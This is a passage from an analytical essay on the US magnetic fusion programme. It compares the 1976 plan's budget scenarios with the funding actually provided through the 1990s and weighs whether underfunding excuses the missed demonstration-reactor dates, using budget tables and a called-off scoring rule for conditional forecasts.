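On the popular chart, money is the only thing that changes the date. The planners' own graph of the Logics had separate lines for reference and pessimistic DEMO dates, but retellings usually give one year for each budget. In 1979, GAO thought it premature to assume that researchers had identified all the problems they would meet, and noted that earlier predictions of commercial fusion had proved too optimistic. In an MIT undergraduate thesis, *Examination of the United States domestic fusion program*, Merriman (2015) compared scientists' forecasts with planned and actual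 budgets, and blamed the delays on both technical and economic setbacks.

The black line for actual funding also counts only American money, although other countries did most of the world's fusion research. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), from the Washington think tank IFP, puts worldwide funding at nearly $1.3 billion a year by the early 1980s. That is about $850 million in FY1978 dollars, compared with the $715 million that Logic III called for in fiscal 1983. Europe, Japan and the United States each built a large tokamak and much of their work overlapped, so the world was not following Logic III. But researchers shared results. A West German team discovered in 1982 how to make a tokamak hold its plasma much better, and American laboratories could use the discovery without paying for it. These foreign programmes also count against the claim that nobody put serious money into fusion.

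The last omission is that the planners' cost estimates, which determine how high every curve on the chart sits, were rough. The Daily Kos post allows one rough check. It puts the cost of ITER, which will not generate electricity, at $15 billion, while the planners' estimate for all four machines after TFTR, including the DEMO, was about $11 billion in 2013 dollars. Some of the post's other figures are unreliable, and sharing the work among many countries may have made ITER more expensive. But if the machines had cost three times what the planners guessed, the 58 years in the illustration would become 174. Logic II's construction budget would have paid for only a third of its machines by 2005, and the "moderate" curve would have needed a much later date or the label "never".

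## What was spent, compared with what the plan assumed

The planners had to estimate the cost of machines that nobody had designed, but the actual budgets are on record. OTA's *Data for Figures*, an appendix to its 1987 report on fusion, lists every yearly budget up to fiscal 1988 and splits it into operations, equipment and construction. The Energy Department supplied the figures, along with a price index for each kind of spending. The third column below is the sum of the three parts, each converted separately into FY1978 dollars. The last two columns are the planners' yearly totals, which are also in FY1978 dollars from fiscal 1978 onwards. All amounts are in millions.

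| Fiscal year | Budget, current dollars | Budget, FY1978 dollars | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 166 | 192 | 159 | 159 |
| 1977 | 316 | 342 | 274 | 304 |
| 1978 | 332 | 332 | 303 | 410 |
| 1979 | 355 | 329 | 291 | 430 |
| 1980 | 350 | 293 | 329 | 527 |
| 1981 | 394 | 290 | 386 | 648 |
| 1982 | 451 | 297 | 403 | 755 |
| 1983 | 461 | 279 | 389 | 715 |
| 1984 | 468 | 264 | 413 | 650 |
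| 1985 | 430 | 230 | 415 | 686 |
| 1986 | 362 | 181 | 506 | 794 |
| 1987 (estimate) | 327 | 156 | 573 | 835 |
| 1988 (request) | 320 | 149 | 572 | 879 |

The planners' totals for fiscal 1976 and 1977 are probably in the dollars of those years, since the 1976 figure is close to the actual budget before adjustment for inflation. Their cost estimate for each programme counts only spending from fiscal 1978, so the comparison here starts in that year. Another table in OTA's appendix gives $341 million for 1987 and $346 million for 1988, but using those figures would make little difference here.

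From fiscal 1978 onwards, spending was below Logic III, which called for a plant in 1998. It was above Logic II, which called for a plant in the early 21st century, in fiscal 1978 and 1979, and fell below it in fiscal 1980. Cumulative spending from fiscal 1978 was still slightly above the Logic II total at the end of 1980, at $955 million against $923 million, but fell behind during the following year.

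The choice of price index affects the size of the shortfall more than its timing. The Energy Department's index for operations doubled between fiscal 1978 and 1986, while consumer prices rose by about two thirds. Adjusted for consumer prices, the 1986 budget is worth $215 million instead of $181 million, but spending still falls below Logic III in 1978 and below Logic II in 1980.

### Where the shortfall fell

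The gap was much wider in construction than in operations. These are the totals for fiscal 1978 to 1988, in millions of FY1978 dollars:

| | Provided | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2,044 | 2,980 | 4,067 |
| Construction | 525 | 1,301 | 2,765 |
| Equipment | 233 | 299 | 497 |
| **Total** | **2,802** | **4,580** | **7,329** |

Over these eleven years, the programme received 69 per cent of the operating money in Logic II but only 40 per cent of the construction money. For Logic III, the shares were 50 and 19 per cent. Construction spending kept pace with Logic II until 1980, then fell from $114 million in fiscal 1982 to $8 million in fiscal 1987, in current dollars. Under Logic II, 1987 would have been the decade's busiest year for construction, with $221 million in FY1978 dollars for a prototype reactor and several large experiments. Instead, the laboratories had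 staff and running experiments but almost nothing new under construction.

### What presidents asked for

No president asked for Logic III, so Congress alone does not explain the missing money. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1976 that a DEMO could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The administration had seen a schedule for a DEMO in the late 1990s and chosen a slower, cheaper one. The committee called the slippage "unacceptable", told the agency to aim for the late 1990s and authorised extra money. For fiscal 1977, the president requested $291 million and Congress voted $316 million, which was more than the plan assumed for that year under either Logic II ($274 million) or Logic III ($304 million).

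That was the high point in constant dollars. For fiscal 1978, the president requested $371 million, $39 million less than the Logic III budget, and Congress cut this to $332 million. From fiscal 1978 to 1987, presidents requested $4.05 billion and Congress voted $3.94 billion, or 97 per cent of the requests. Congress voted more than the president requested in four of those ten years.

### The 1979 estimates and the 1980 Act

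In 1979 the House Science and Technology Committee asked the Energy Department what it would cost to have a DEMO running by 1995 or by 2000. The department estimated $12.1 billion for 1995, with yearly budgets rising above $1 billion, and $11.9 billion for 2000, with yearly budgets peaking at $700 million. Both totals covered spending from 1981 onward, in 1981 dollars. As in the 1976 plan, the earlier plant would cost about the same in total but far more per year.

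These estimates were well below those of 1976. After adjustment for consumer prices, $11.9 billion in 1981 is about $8.5 billion in FY1978 dollars, compared with the $14.1 billion that the government would still have had to spend from fiscal 1981 onwards under Logic III, which aimed at a plant two years earlier. The official cost estimate for a DEMO around the end of the century had fallen by about 40 per cent in three years. The Congressional Research Service does not explain the drop. The department may have planned fewer backup machines or been more optimistic about the tokamak. If the lower estimate was right, the budgets of the early 1980s fell less short of what was needed than a comparison with Logic III suggests. The plan for 2000 needed an average of about $600 million a year in 1981 dollars, and Congress provided $394 million in fiscal 1981.

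Congress then wrote the goal into law in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 7 October 1980. The act set target dates of 1990 for an engineering device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor. Dean describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. He does not say which year's dollars these are, and an allowance for inflation may explain most of the gap between his figure and the department's $11.9 billion.

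The Act set goals and authorised spending, but it did not provide the money. A US federal programme can spend only what Congress appropriates separately, normally every year, and Congress never appropriated what the Act authorised. Spending $20 billion evenly over 20 years would have meant $8 billion by the end of fiscal 1988. The budgets from fiscal 1981 to 1988 total $3.2 billion in current dollars, and the largest was $468 million.

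### The cuts under Reagan

President Ronald Reagan took office three months after Carter signed the Act. His first budget cut most civilian energy research heavily but spared fusion. The request for renewable energy research fell from $654 million to $242 million in one year, while the request for fusion rose from $396 million to $460 million. In fiscal 1987, magnetic fusion was still the Energy Department's fifth-largest research and development programme, behind programmes in weapons, naval reactors, high-energy physics and basic energy sciences, according to *Fusion as a Research Program*, a chapter of OTA's report.

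In current dollars, the fusion budget grew until fiscal 1984. Inflation offset the increases, so in FY1978 dollars the budget stayed between $290 million and $297 million from 1980 to 1982 and then began to fall. The cuts that people noticed began with fiscal 1985, when Congress voted $53 million less than the president had requested. The president then lowered his next request by $93 million, and Congress cut another $28 million from that. In FY1978 dollars, the budget fell by about 40 per cent between 1984 and 1987.

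The dates slipped at the same time. In 1984 the House Committee on Appropriations complained that Energy Department officials were now putting practical fusion power 40 to 50 years away. The following year's plan (Department of Energy 1985) aimed at "cost-effective progress" towards fusion as "a future energy option", though the law still called for a demonstration reactor in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has not mentioned an explicit target date since the late 1980s.

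### New dates and new budgets in 1990

In March 1990, eight people from fusion laboratories, universities and industry, including Dean, proposed another schedule in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990). The yearly budget would reach about $600 million by the mid-1990s and stay there for about ten years, until construction began on the DEMO, which would run in about 2020. The eight signed the plan as an "ad hoc" committee, though readers sometimes take it for a government plan. Most of them ran programmes that would receive the money.

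Their plan had fewer steps than Logic III. The United States would build a Compact Ignition Tokamak for about $800 million, to study a plasma that mostly heats itself. It would then pay roughly a third of the cost of ITER, the international test reactor, and build its own DEMO for about $4 billion. The 1976 planners had estimated $1.2 billion for a DEMO, or about $2.4 billion in 1990 dollars at consumer prices, so the expected cost had risen even after inflation.

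In September, the Energy Department's Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, led by the former presidential science adviser Guyford Stever, recommended 2025 for the DEMO. The committee assumed that the budget would rise from $318 million in fiscal 1990 to $620 million in fiscal 1996 and that the government would build the Compact Ignition Tokamak. The department adopted the date, but the budget did not rise as assumed, and the department dropped the tokamak.

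The committee's budget was modest by the standards of 1976. Adjusted for consumer prices, its $620 million is about $260 million in FY1978 dollars if the committee was working in 1996 dollars, or $310 million if it was working in 1990 dollars. Logic II called for $571 million that year. Even if Congress had accepted Stever's figures in full, the programme would have had about half of Logic II's budget, so one would expect a DEMO at least twenty years later than Logic II's.

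### The cuts of 1996 and 1997

The fusion budget was $365 million in fiscal 1995. The Department of Energy's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* presented fusion as an important part of the department's long-term energy strategy, but Congress voted $244 million for fiscal 1996, a third less than the year before and 40 per cent less than the department had requested. For fiscal 1997 it voted $225 million. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is $91 million in FY1978 dollars, compared with the $582 million that Logic II called for that year and the $703 million that Logic III called for.

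The funding cuts also ended some of the larger projects. Congress ended plans for the Tokamak Physics Experiment, a successor to TFTR. It then ordered the Department of Energy to shut down TFTR, which closed in 1997, and to leave the ITER project, which it did in 1998. In its next budget request, the department still gave "a practical energy source" as the long-range goal, but it expected to pursue that goal through scientific innovation and more foreign collaboration.

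### Advice after the cuts

Expert panels kept recommending more money, though they now asked for smaller sums and were less willing to promise a date. In 1995 a panel of PCAST, the President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology, proposed a "budget-constrained strategy" that combined a strong domestic programme in plasma science and fusion technology, a share in an international experiment on ignition, and international work on materials that become less radioactive than others when exposed to neutrons. In 1997 a second PCAST panel, also chaired by John Holdren, found that the budget of about $230 million was too low even for that strategy. It recommended a gradual rise to $328 million in 2003. According to Dean, the budget stayed "essentially flat".

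In 1999 a task force advising the energy secretary concluded that scientists could and would achieve a controlled reaction with enough energy gain for a commercial plant. It said the timing would depend on the scientists' creativity, skilful management, adequate funding and effective international cooperation, among other things. This is a conditional forecast, but nobody could check it because it gives neither a date nor a budget.

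Inertial fusion researchers, who use lasers or particle beams to compress small fuel pellets, were more definite. In 1998 they proposed spending $35 million to $40 million a year until 2002 and then about $80 million a year. They expected a decision around 2011 on a $2 billion engineering test facility and another around 2023 on a $3 billion demonstration plant. Dean wrote that the money for this timetable had not come by 2004 either. Leaders of the magnetic and inertial programmes had meanwhile agreed on a joint "roadmap" with no dates.

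| Proposal | DEMO date | Money wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department estimates, 1979 | 1995 or 2000 | $12.1 billion or $11.9 billion from 1981, in 1981 dollars | $394 million in fiscal 1981, rising to $468 million in fiscal 1984 and then falling |
| Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, 1980 | 2000 | $20 billion over 20 years | $3.2 billion in the first eight budgets |
| Baldwin and colleagues, 1990 | 2020 | About $600 million a year by the mid-1990s | $365 million in fiscal 1995, then $244 million |
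| Stever's committee, 1990 | 2025 | $620 million in fiscal 1996 | $244 million in fiscal 1996 |
| PCAST panel, 1997 | None | $328 million in 2003 | Roughly flat |

Research on burning plasmas, which mostly heat themselves, resumed in the early 2000s. The Energy Department's advisers thought an American or international experiment would probably need more than $100 million a year, which they wanted added to the existing budget. The United States rejoined ITER in January 2003, and the later official date of about 2040 for a DEMO depended on ITER.

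### What the $36 billion and the $11 billion cover

Baldwin and colleagues also give a widely used measure of the shortfall. They put the 1976 estimate at $36 billion in 1990 dollars and actual spending at about $11 billion, "less than a third". The two figures cover different periods. The $36 billion covers the American programme from its start in the early 1950s until the DEMO first operates, including $3 billion the government had already spent by 1976. The $11 billion is all US spending through fiscal 1990.

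Without the $3 billion, the government had spent about $8 billion of a further $33 billion by 1990, or roughly a quarter. But the $33 billion was meant to last until 1998 or 2005. In the same dollars, the planners would have spent about $13 billion by 1990 under Logic II and $20 billion under Logic III. The programme had therefore received about 60 per cent of the planned money under Logic II and 40 per cent under Logic III. These shares are rough, because the group rounded its totals to the nearest billion, but they are close to those from OTA's figures to 1988.

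Baldwin and colleagues also wrote that funding had never risen to "even the lowest-budget case" in the 1976 plan, meaning Logic II, the case with a DEMO in 2005. According to OTA's figures, this was untrue in fiscal 1978 and 1979, when spending was above Logic II. Baldwin and colleagues were right that the 1990 budget was worth less than half the 1977 budget.

The total kept growing slowly after that. If Congress had held the budget at its 1988 level, adjusted for consumer prices, for another ten years, the government would have spent about $4.7 billion in FY1978 dollars between the start of the plan and 1998, when the Logic III plant was due. That is 30 per cent of the $15.5 billion cost. Actual spending was lower, since the 1996 and 1997 budgets were little more than half the 1988 budget.

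Baldwin and colleagues estimated that their own route to a DEMO would cost $29 billion in all, with $18 billion left to pay. At the fiscal 1990 budget of $318 million a year, paying the rest would have taken 57 years.

### Spending in other countries

The 1976 planners estimated that the United States accounted for a third of the world effort, measured in years of work rather than money. OTA later made a similar comparison of the United States, the European Community and Japan, dividing each budget by the average hourly wage in industry to estimate how many years of labour it would buy.

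| | United States | European Community | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, budget | $350 million | $264 million | $230 million |
| 1980, person-years | 23,165 | 21,404 | 19,430 |
| 1984, budget | $468 million | $298 million | $251 million |
| 1984, person-years | 24,584 | 31,086 | 18,600 |
| 1986, budget | $362 million | $338 million | $381 million |
| 1986, person-years | 17,310 | 28,990 | 18,300 |

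The United States accounted for 36 per cent of the three programmes' person-years in 1980 and 27 per cent in 1986, when Europe's programme was by far the largest. The person-years are only estimates of purchasing power, since fusion laboratories do not pay the average industrial wage and also buy magnets and electricity. The dollar figures are less reliable still, because exchange rates distort them. Japan's budget fell by 10 per cent in yen between 1982 and 1986 but rose by 32 per cent in dollars, because the dollar had weakened. Relative to the size of its economy, Japan spent roughly twice as much on fusion as the United States did in the early 1980s.

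The three programmes together spent about $4.6 billion in FY1978 dollars from 1980 to 1986, at market exchange rates and US consumer prices. Planned spending over the same seven years was $4.8 billion under Logic III and $2.8 billion under Logic II. Western governments and Japan were spending close to what the planners had thought necessary for a plant in 1998, but on three overlapping programmes. A single programme could have done more with the same money, though nobody can say how much more.

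OTA's comparison leaves out China and the Soviet Union, although the Soviet Union was a leader in the field and had two more large tokamaks under consideration in 1976. The IFP think tank estimates that worldwide funding was nearly $1.3 billion a year in the early 1980s. Subtracting OTA's total leaves about $250 million a year for the Soviet Union, China and everyone else. This figure is crude, because the two totals come from different sources and the official rouble exchange rate was a poor guide to what Soviet laboratories could buy.

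Unlike the 1976 planners, Baldwin and colleagues expected the United States to work with other countries to reach a DEMO. Their total was $7 billion below the 1976 estimate, which they attributed to a narrower programme and greater reliance on international collaboration. They counted on Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union to pay for most of ITER. When Congress withdrew from the project in 1998, the United States no longer had a share in an engineering test reactor, and its yearly fusion budget was a small fraction of what building one alone would have cost.

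## The underfunding explanation, premise by premise

Congress provided so much less than the plan assumed that supporters of fusion have a ready answer for anyone who brings up the missed dates. Written out in full, the answer has four steps:

1. The planners' dates depended on funding.
2. The government did not provide the funding.
3. So the missed dates do not prove the forecast wrong.
4. So fusion power would have arrived on time if the government had paid.

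The third statement follows from the first two. If a builder promises a house within a year provided the client pays every month, and the client stops paying in March, the unfinished house doesn't prove the builder wrong. But it also doesn't show that he could have finished on time, since he may have underestimated the price of the roof. Likewise, the funding shortfall doesn't show that fusion would have arrived on time with full funding. That claim needs separate evidence that the planners were right about the costs, the physics and the engineering.

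Supporters rarely state the last step this directly. Dean wrote only that a demonstration plant could have run. The MIT researchers who answered Slashdot readers' questions in 2012 went further. They acknowledged a few over-optimistic predictions in the 1950s, but otherwise called fusion's reputation for always being thirty years away "undeserved". They blamed the delay on funding, which they said had been "continually slashed" since the end of the 1970s.

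### The called-off rule

Bookmakers have a way to deal with a bet whose condition fails. If the horse does not run, they cancel the bet and return the stakes. The called-off rule treats conditional forecasts the same way. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gives to an event if the condition holds, and x for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(p, x) turns the two into a number. Under the called-off rule:

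- if the condition holds, the score is S(p, x);
- if the condition fails, there is no score.

The rule S should be proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A common choice is the Brier score, (p − x)², where lower is better.

Calling off some of the forecasts does not spoil this property. Suppose a planner thinks that Congress will provide the money with probability c and that, if it does, the plant will run on time with probability q. If she announces p, her expected penalty is

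c × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = c × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

Only the term (p − q)² depends on what she announces, so she does best by announcing q, however likely the money is. But the expected penalty for exaggerating shrinks with c, the chance of funding. If she believes 50 per cent and announces 90 per cent, she expects an extra penalty of 0.16 when the money is certain and only 0.008 when she gives it one chance in twenty. Forecasters who doubt that anyone will pay therefore have little to lose by promising a lot. The planners probably weren't in that position in 1976, when their budget was about to double.

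A cancelled forecast gets no score, which is different from a score of zero. Zero is a perfect Brier score, so entering cancelled forecasts as zeros would count them as perfect predictions. Anyone averaging a forecaster's record has to leave them out.

The absence of a fusion plant should barely change readers' views on whether the 1976 planners were right. Suppose someone in 1976 gave a 30 per cent chance that the Logic III budget would produce a plant by about 1998. The budget did not come, and without it hardly anyone expected a plant by then, whether or not the planners were right about the full budget. The absence of a plant was therefore almost equally likely either way, so by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, that person should still say 30 per cent. A sceptic who started at 5 per cent should stay at 5. A chart of the missing money should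 not convince anyone that fusion would have worked, because the forecast for the full budget was never tested.

Even with full funding, the 1976 dates would have been hard to score, because the planners never supplied a p.

### Which forecasts came with a budget

Underfunding can excuse a missed forecast only if the forecast was conditional on funding from the start. The 1976 plan clearly was, but many other fusion forecasts were not. GAO, the congressional auditors, collected several of the latter in its 1979 report.

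| When | Forecast | Funding condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 to about 1958 | A demonstration reactor within ten years | None reported |
| 1970 | Proof of scientific feasibility by 1980 | None reported |
| 1973 | Breakeven in the late 1970s | None reported |
| 1975 | Breakeven with lasers or particle beams in fiscal 1978 | None reported |
| 1976 | A DEMO between 1990 and 2005 | Four budgets, one for each date |

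Atomic Energy Commission officials gave Congress the three forecasts from 1970 to 1975, and in 1973 they said they were slightly ahead of schedule. By 1979 scientists had pushed breakeven back to the mid-1980s for magnetic fusion and to between 1984 and 1988 for lasers and beams. The officials may have mentioned budgets in testimony that the auditors left out, but that would not help the underfunding explanation much, because funding was rising at the time. The government spent about $75 million on both kinds of fusion in 1973 and an estimated $500 million in fiscal 1979. Over the last six of those years, it spent nearly one and a half times as much as in the previous 23. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but not most of it. The auditors attributed the slippage to researchers running into problems with one design and moving to another.

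The MIT group was wrong to confine the over-optimism to the 1950s, because some predictions from the late 1970s also came without conditions. A San Diego Reader feature set in February 1979 described four American groups racing to control a fusion reaction and reported that nearly everyone involved expected the race to be over by 1981.

Other statements give no date. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, opens with a 1972 line by Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet tokamak work: "Fusion will be ready when society needs it." This is a conditional forecast of a sort, but it can't be proved false, because one can always say that a society without fusion power hasn't needed it enough.

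The MIT group measured the distance to fusion in money instead of years, writing that it was "about $80-billion away", counting funding worldwide. Logic III of the 1976 plan, from fiscal 1978 to the first run of the DEMO, comes to about $55 billion in 2012 dollars. After more than thirty years of research in several countries, supporters thought the remaining cost was larger than the original estimate. One possible reason is that a worldwide programme with overlapping machines costs more than a single national one. But if the 1976 estimate was too low, Congress could have funded the plan in full and still had no plant in 1998.

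In favour of the 1976 forecast, its supporters can say that nobody invented the excuse afterwards. The planners published the condition 22 years before the Logic III plant was due. In 1979, with 19 years still to go, fusion officials told the auditors that the programme had been following Logic III "until recently" and would now miss its dates. They said they had received 7 per cent less than they requested for fiscal 1977 and 28 per cent less for fiscal 1978. (These percentages imply requests of roughly $170 million and $210 million, so they probably refer to operating money only, and to the fusion office's own requests rather than the president's.)

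Funding mattered least for the nearest date. According to GAO's table of the 1976 estimates, TFTR, the tokamak meant to prove scientific feasibility, would start running in 1981 under every plan except Logic I, which left the date open. Cumulative spending stayed ahead of Logic II until fiscal 1981, so the funding condition held for nearly all of the construction period. Officials nevertheless blamed limited funds when they told the auditors that the machine would not be finished until March 1982. Conn dates its first operation to late 1982, more than a year after the planners' date. That is a modest delay for a large machine, but it still counts against the forecast under the called-off rule.

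### Why the money did not come

The second premise, that the government did not provide the money, is plainly true, but the reason is harder to establish. The cuts are evidence against the plan if Congress made them because the research was going badly, but they are not evidence either way if its reasons had nothing to do with fusion.

Conn argues for the outside causes, writing that every large rise or fall in American fusion budgets since 1970 followed an event beyond the researchers' control. He lists the 1973 oil shock, the 1985 summit where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to work together on fusion, and the Republican victory in the 1994 congressional elections. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, takes a similar view in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He writes that fusion's fortunes roughly tracked "societal pull", such as the price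 of oil, sometimes with a delay. He attributes the programme's subsequent twenty years of stagnation to too little investment in solving the problems, rather than to the physics.

Conn's best example is laser fusion. Researchers had been asking since the mid-1980s for a laser large enough to ignite a fuel pellet, but nuclear weapons designers opposed it because they preferred to spend the money on underground tests. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, the designers came to support the laser and the government approved the National Ignition Facility. Yearly spending on this kind of fusion rose to more than $500 million, over two and a half times its earlier level. By Conn's account, the experimental results were very good but had not suddenly become spectacular, so they don't explain the increase.

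Oil prices do not explain the beginning of the shortfall, however. They more than doubled between 1978 and 1980, during the Iranian revolution and its aftermath, while the fusion budget fell in constant dollars and the programme fell behind the plan. They also do not explain the timing of the later cuts very well, since the budget began to fall in fiscal 1985 and the steepest drop in the oil price came in 1986. A delay between price and budget changes could account for part of the mismatch, but Paz-Soldan does not say how long it should be, and with a free choice of delay one could match the budget to almost anything. A general squeeze on federal spending seems a better explanation for the late 1970s, since GAO notes that the administration kept its fiscal 1980 request austere to hold down inflation.

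There is also evidence that technical judgement affected funding. GAO attributed some of the funding increases of the 1970s to announcements of possible breakthroughs. Two outside reviews in June 1978 advised caution. A group advising the Energy Department thought it "too risky at this stage" to concentrate on one type of machine, and wanted more engineering work and more basic research on a wider range of designs. A working group set up by the White House science office criticised attempts "to move ahead too rapidly" without properly assessing existing results. The reviewers gave the government technical reasons not to fund the fastest schedule just when the programme was falling behind it, though they did not say that fusion would fail.

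When money ran short, fusion officials protected physics and cut the reactor engineering budget by $13 million (22 per cent) in fiscal 1977 and $25 million (33 per cent) in fiscal 1978. GAO approved, reasoning that extra engineering would be of only marginal benefit if TFTR failed to reach breakeven. This was a sensible way to run a programme on a limited budget, but it delayed the work that seventeen of the planners' twenty-one DEMO areas depended on.

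Conn's history includes similar cases, although his thesis is about outside events. The government turned down a large theta pinch, one of the three main designs of 1976, because experimental results were discouraging. In the 1980s the Energy Department spent close to $400 million on a magnetic mirror machine, the MFTF-B, and cancelled its programme as soon as the machine was ready. The department could not afford to run both the MFTF-B and TFTR, a tokamak. It kept the tokamak because its results were strong, while existing mirror machines had performed below expectations. Outside events seem to have determined most of the total fusion budget, while research results largely determined which designs received funding.

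Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, suggests that doubts affected total funding too. A nuclear engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology who defended the programme, he observed that as funding fell, decision-makers' views had come to resemble those of a small group of persistent critics more than those of most fusion scientists. He does not show that the doubts caused the cuts, and officials who had already decided to save money may have welcomed a respectable reason. He also thought the critics were wrong on the technical points. If he was right, their influence would count as another outside event, because a cut based on a mistaken argument is not evidence about the physics.

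### A Congress that pays only when the physics goes well

How much this matters depends on what a forecast such as "a plant by 1998 if the money comes" means. On the evidential reading, it means that most possible histories in which the money comes have a plant by 1998. On the causal reading, it means that providing the money would cause a plant to be built by 1998. The two readings usually agree, but they can differ when funders respond to results.

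Suppose early experiments have a 40 per cent chance of showing that the physics is favourable. With full funding, the plant arrives on time in 90 per cent of cases if the physics is favourable and in 10 per cent if it is not. If Congress waits for the experiments and pays only when they go well, the evidential probability of an on-time plant given full funding is 90 per cent, because the physics is favourable whenever Congress pays. If Congress had to pay whatever the results, the plant would arrive on time in only 42 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1).

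The underfunding explanation depends on another number, the probability that the plan would have succeeded if funded, given that it was not. In this example, Congress withholds the money only if it has seen poor results, so that probability is 10 per cent. The table adds two other ways in which Congress might decide.

| How Congress decides | Chance of a plant on time, where Congress pays | Chance if Congress had to pay regardless | Chance where Congress refused, had it paid |
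|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only if the physics is favourable | 90% | 42% | 10% |
| Pays in 80% of favourable cases and 30% of unfavourable ones | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Pays or refuses according to the price of oil | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The percentages in the table are invented. The called-off rule rewards forecasters for getting the evidential probability right. In the first row, a forecaster who always says 90 per cent would have an excellent record, but anyone who used that record to argue that Congress should have paid in the cases where it refused would be wrong nine times out of ten. If Conn is right and outside events alone set the budget, all the numbers in a row are the same and the distinction doesn't matter. The programme's history looks most like the middle row, although nobody can say how far the refusals should lower the estimate.

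The planners mixed the two readings. They gave each Logic a budget, as though funding determined progress, but they also expected good or bad results to change their funding. If Congress had followed their plan, it would have stopped funding a tokamak that performed poorly.

A real programme now resembles the first row. Paz-Soldan describes a federal scheme, modelled on the approach that helped to build SpaceX, in which fusion companies receive public money only when they hit agreed technical targets. This is a good way to protect taxpayers. But in a few years, the companies that received the most public money will also be the ones that made the most progress, and we will learn little from this about the money's effect, because the companies had to make progress before receiving it.

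Private investment raises the same problem. Gilinsky (2024), a physicist and former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts that Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, drew confidence from the $5 billion that private investors had put into fusion, since somebody must think it had a good chance of working. Gilinsky replied that the investors had surely drawn their own confidence from enthusiastic fusion physicists. Funding is evidence about the physics only if the funders know something that the physicists have not told them. The same reasoning helps fusion's supporters, because a refusal to fund fusion by a Congress that knew little about plasmas is not much evidence about the physics either.

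### Whether money could have bought a plant

Evidence that the planners were right would have to come from physics and engineering, where defenders and critics disagree about what kind of problem fusion is. The MIT group listed ten areas of unfinished work, including building walls that survive the neutrons, breeding enough tritium, and keeping sudden losses of confinement to less than one a year. It said fusion is not a money pit because researchers know what the challenges are, and that with adequate support "these challenges will be overcome". On this view, money is the main thing missing. But the list also includes the open question of whether new instabilities will appear in plasmas that mostly heat themselves, and no budget can guarantee a favorable answer by a given date. GAO gave much the same warning in 1979.

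The Energy Department objected to parts of that warning in its reply to a draft of the report. It agreed that its statements should not be misleading or "inappropriately optimistic" and that its strategy carried high risk, but it wanted the auditors to mention the very large payoff if fusion succeeded. That was a fair point, because a large payoff can justify an expensive gamble. But the size of the payoff doesn't make the predicted date more likely to be right.

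Gilinsky sides with the critics. He puts total US government spending on fusion at $35 billion, with probably as much again spent abroad, and says that scientists still do not know what works. He rejects supporters' frequent comparison of fusion to the Moon landings, arguing that engineers in the 1960s already had rockets and communications that worked on a smaller scale, and that nobody involved doubted the trip was possible. Fission power stations came after Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile, which cost about $50 million in today's money, showed that a controlled fission reaction was possible, and fusion has not had an equivalent demonstration.

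A supporter of the underfunding explanation could answer that fission was unusually easy to demonstrate. A fission pile works at room temperature, while a fusion plasma loses heat less easily as it gets bigger, so even the demonstration of principle needs a large and expensive machine. Gilinsky himself reports that fusion experts think a large enough facility is the key. If so, a government that refuses to pay until someone proves the principle may wait indefinitely. This is a good argument that money was necessary, but it doesn't show that the sums in the 1976 plan were sufficient, which the last step of the explanation requires.

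Lawrence Lidsky, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, objected that even if the programme produced a reactor, no one would want it. Lidsky (1983) called the problems of deuterium and tritium fuel "enormous, probably insurmountable". He argued that the neutrons this fuel releases would make the reactor large, complex, expensive and unreliable. He preferred research on fuels that release few or no neutrons, although he admitted that nobody knew how to build a reactor that could ignite them.

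Stacey replied to Lidsky sixteen years later, in 1999. Lidsky had put the plasma's minimum radius at two to three metres, but Stacey thought that newer ways of running a tokamak would need a metre or less. Lidsky also thought the machine too complex to work reliably. Stacey pointed to the design of ITER, which had taken about 1,500 person-years of engineering and $800 million of supporting research, and which national and international reviewers had judged workable. He estimated that in the middle of the twenty-first century fusion electricity would cost about 50 per cent more than electricity from advanced fission plants. Much of Stacey's case rests on materials that were still under development when he wrote, and his cost estimate does little to rebut Lidsky's claim that nobody would buy fusion.

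Lidsky's objection gives a reason why a well-informed government might have stopped paying for fusion even if the physics was going well. It does not directly challenge the planners' dates, because a DEMO could have started up in 1998 and still shown electricity companies that they should buy another kind of plant. Utility experts had told GAO much the same in 1979, when they worried that the tokamak was the most complex of the designs and might be too expensive for a commercial plant. The underfunding explanation leaves out the possibility that the buyer lost interest after looking at the product.

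William Parkins, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later became chief scientist at Rockwell International, took the economic argument furthest. In a letter to a physics magazine, Parkins (1997) called fusion power a "hopeless objective". One supporter's reply in Physics Today (1997) pointed out that outside reviewers had repeatedly praised the research. This defended the science well but didn't answer Parkins's objection to the power plant. In March 2006, a few months after his death, Science published a longer article in which he argued that fusion plants would cost too much to build and maintain. According to BioEd Online's *Fusion power gets slammed*, supporters said his arguments about cost were not new. *Article in Science on Fusion* (2006), a notice from Fusion Power Associates, called the article a rehash full of outdated facts, but also reported that the editor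 of Science had found it "pretty convincing".

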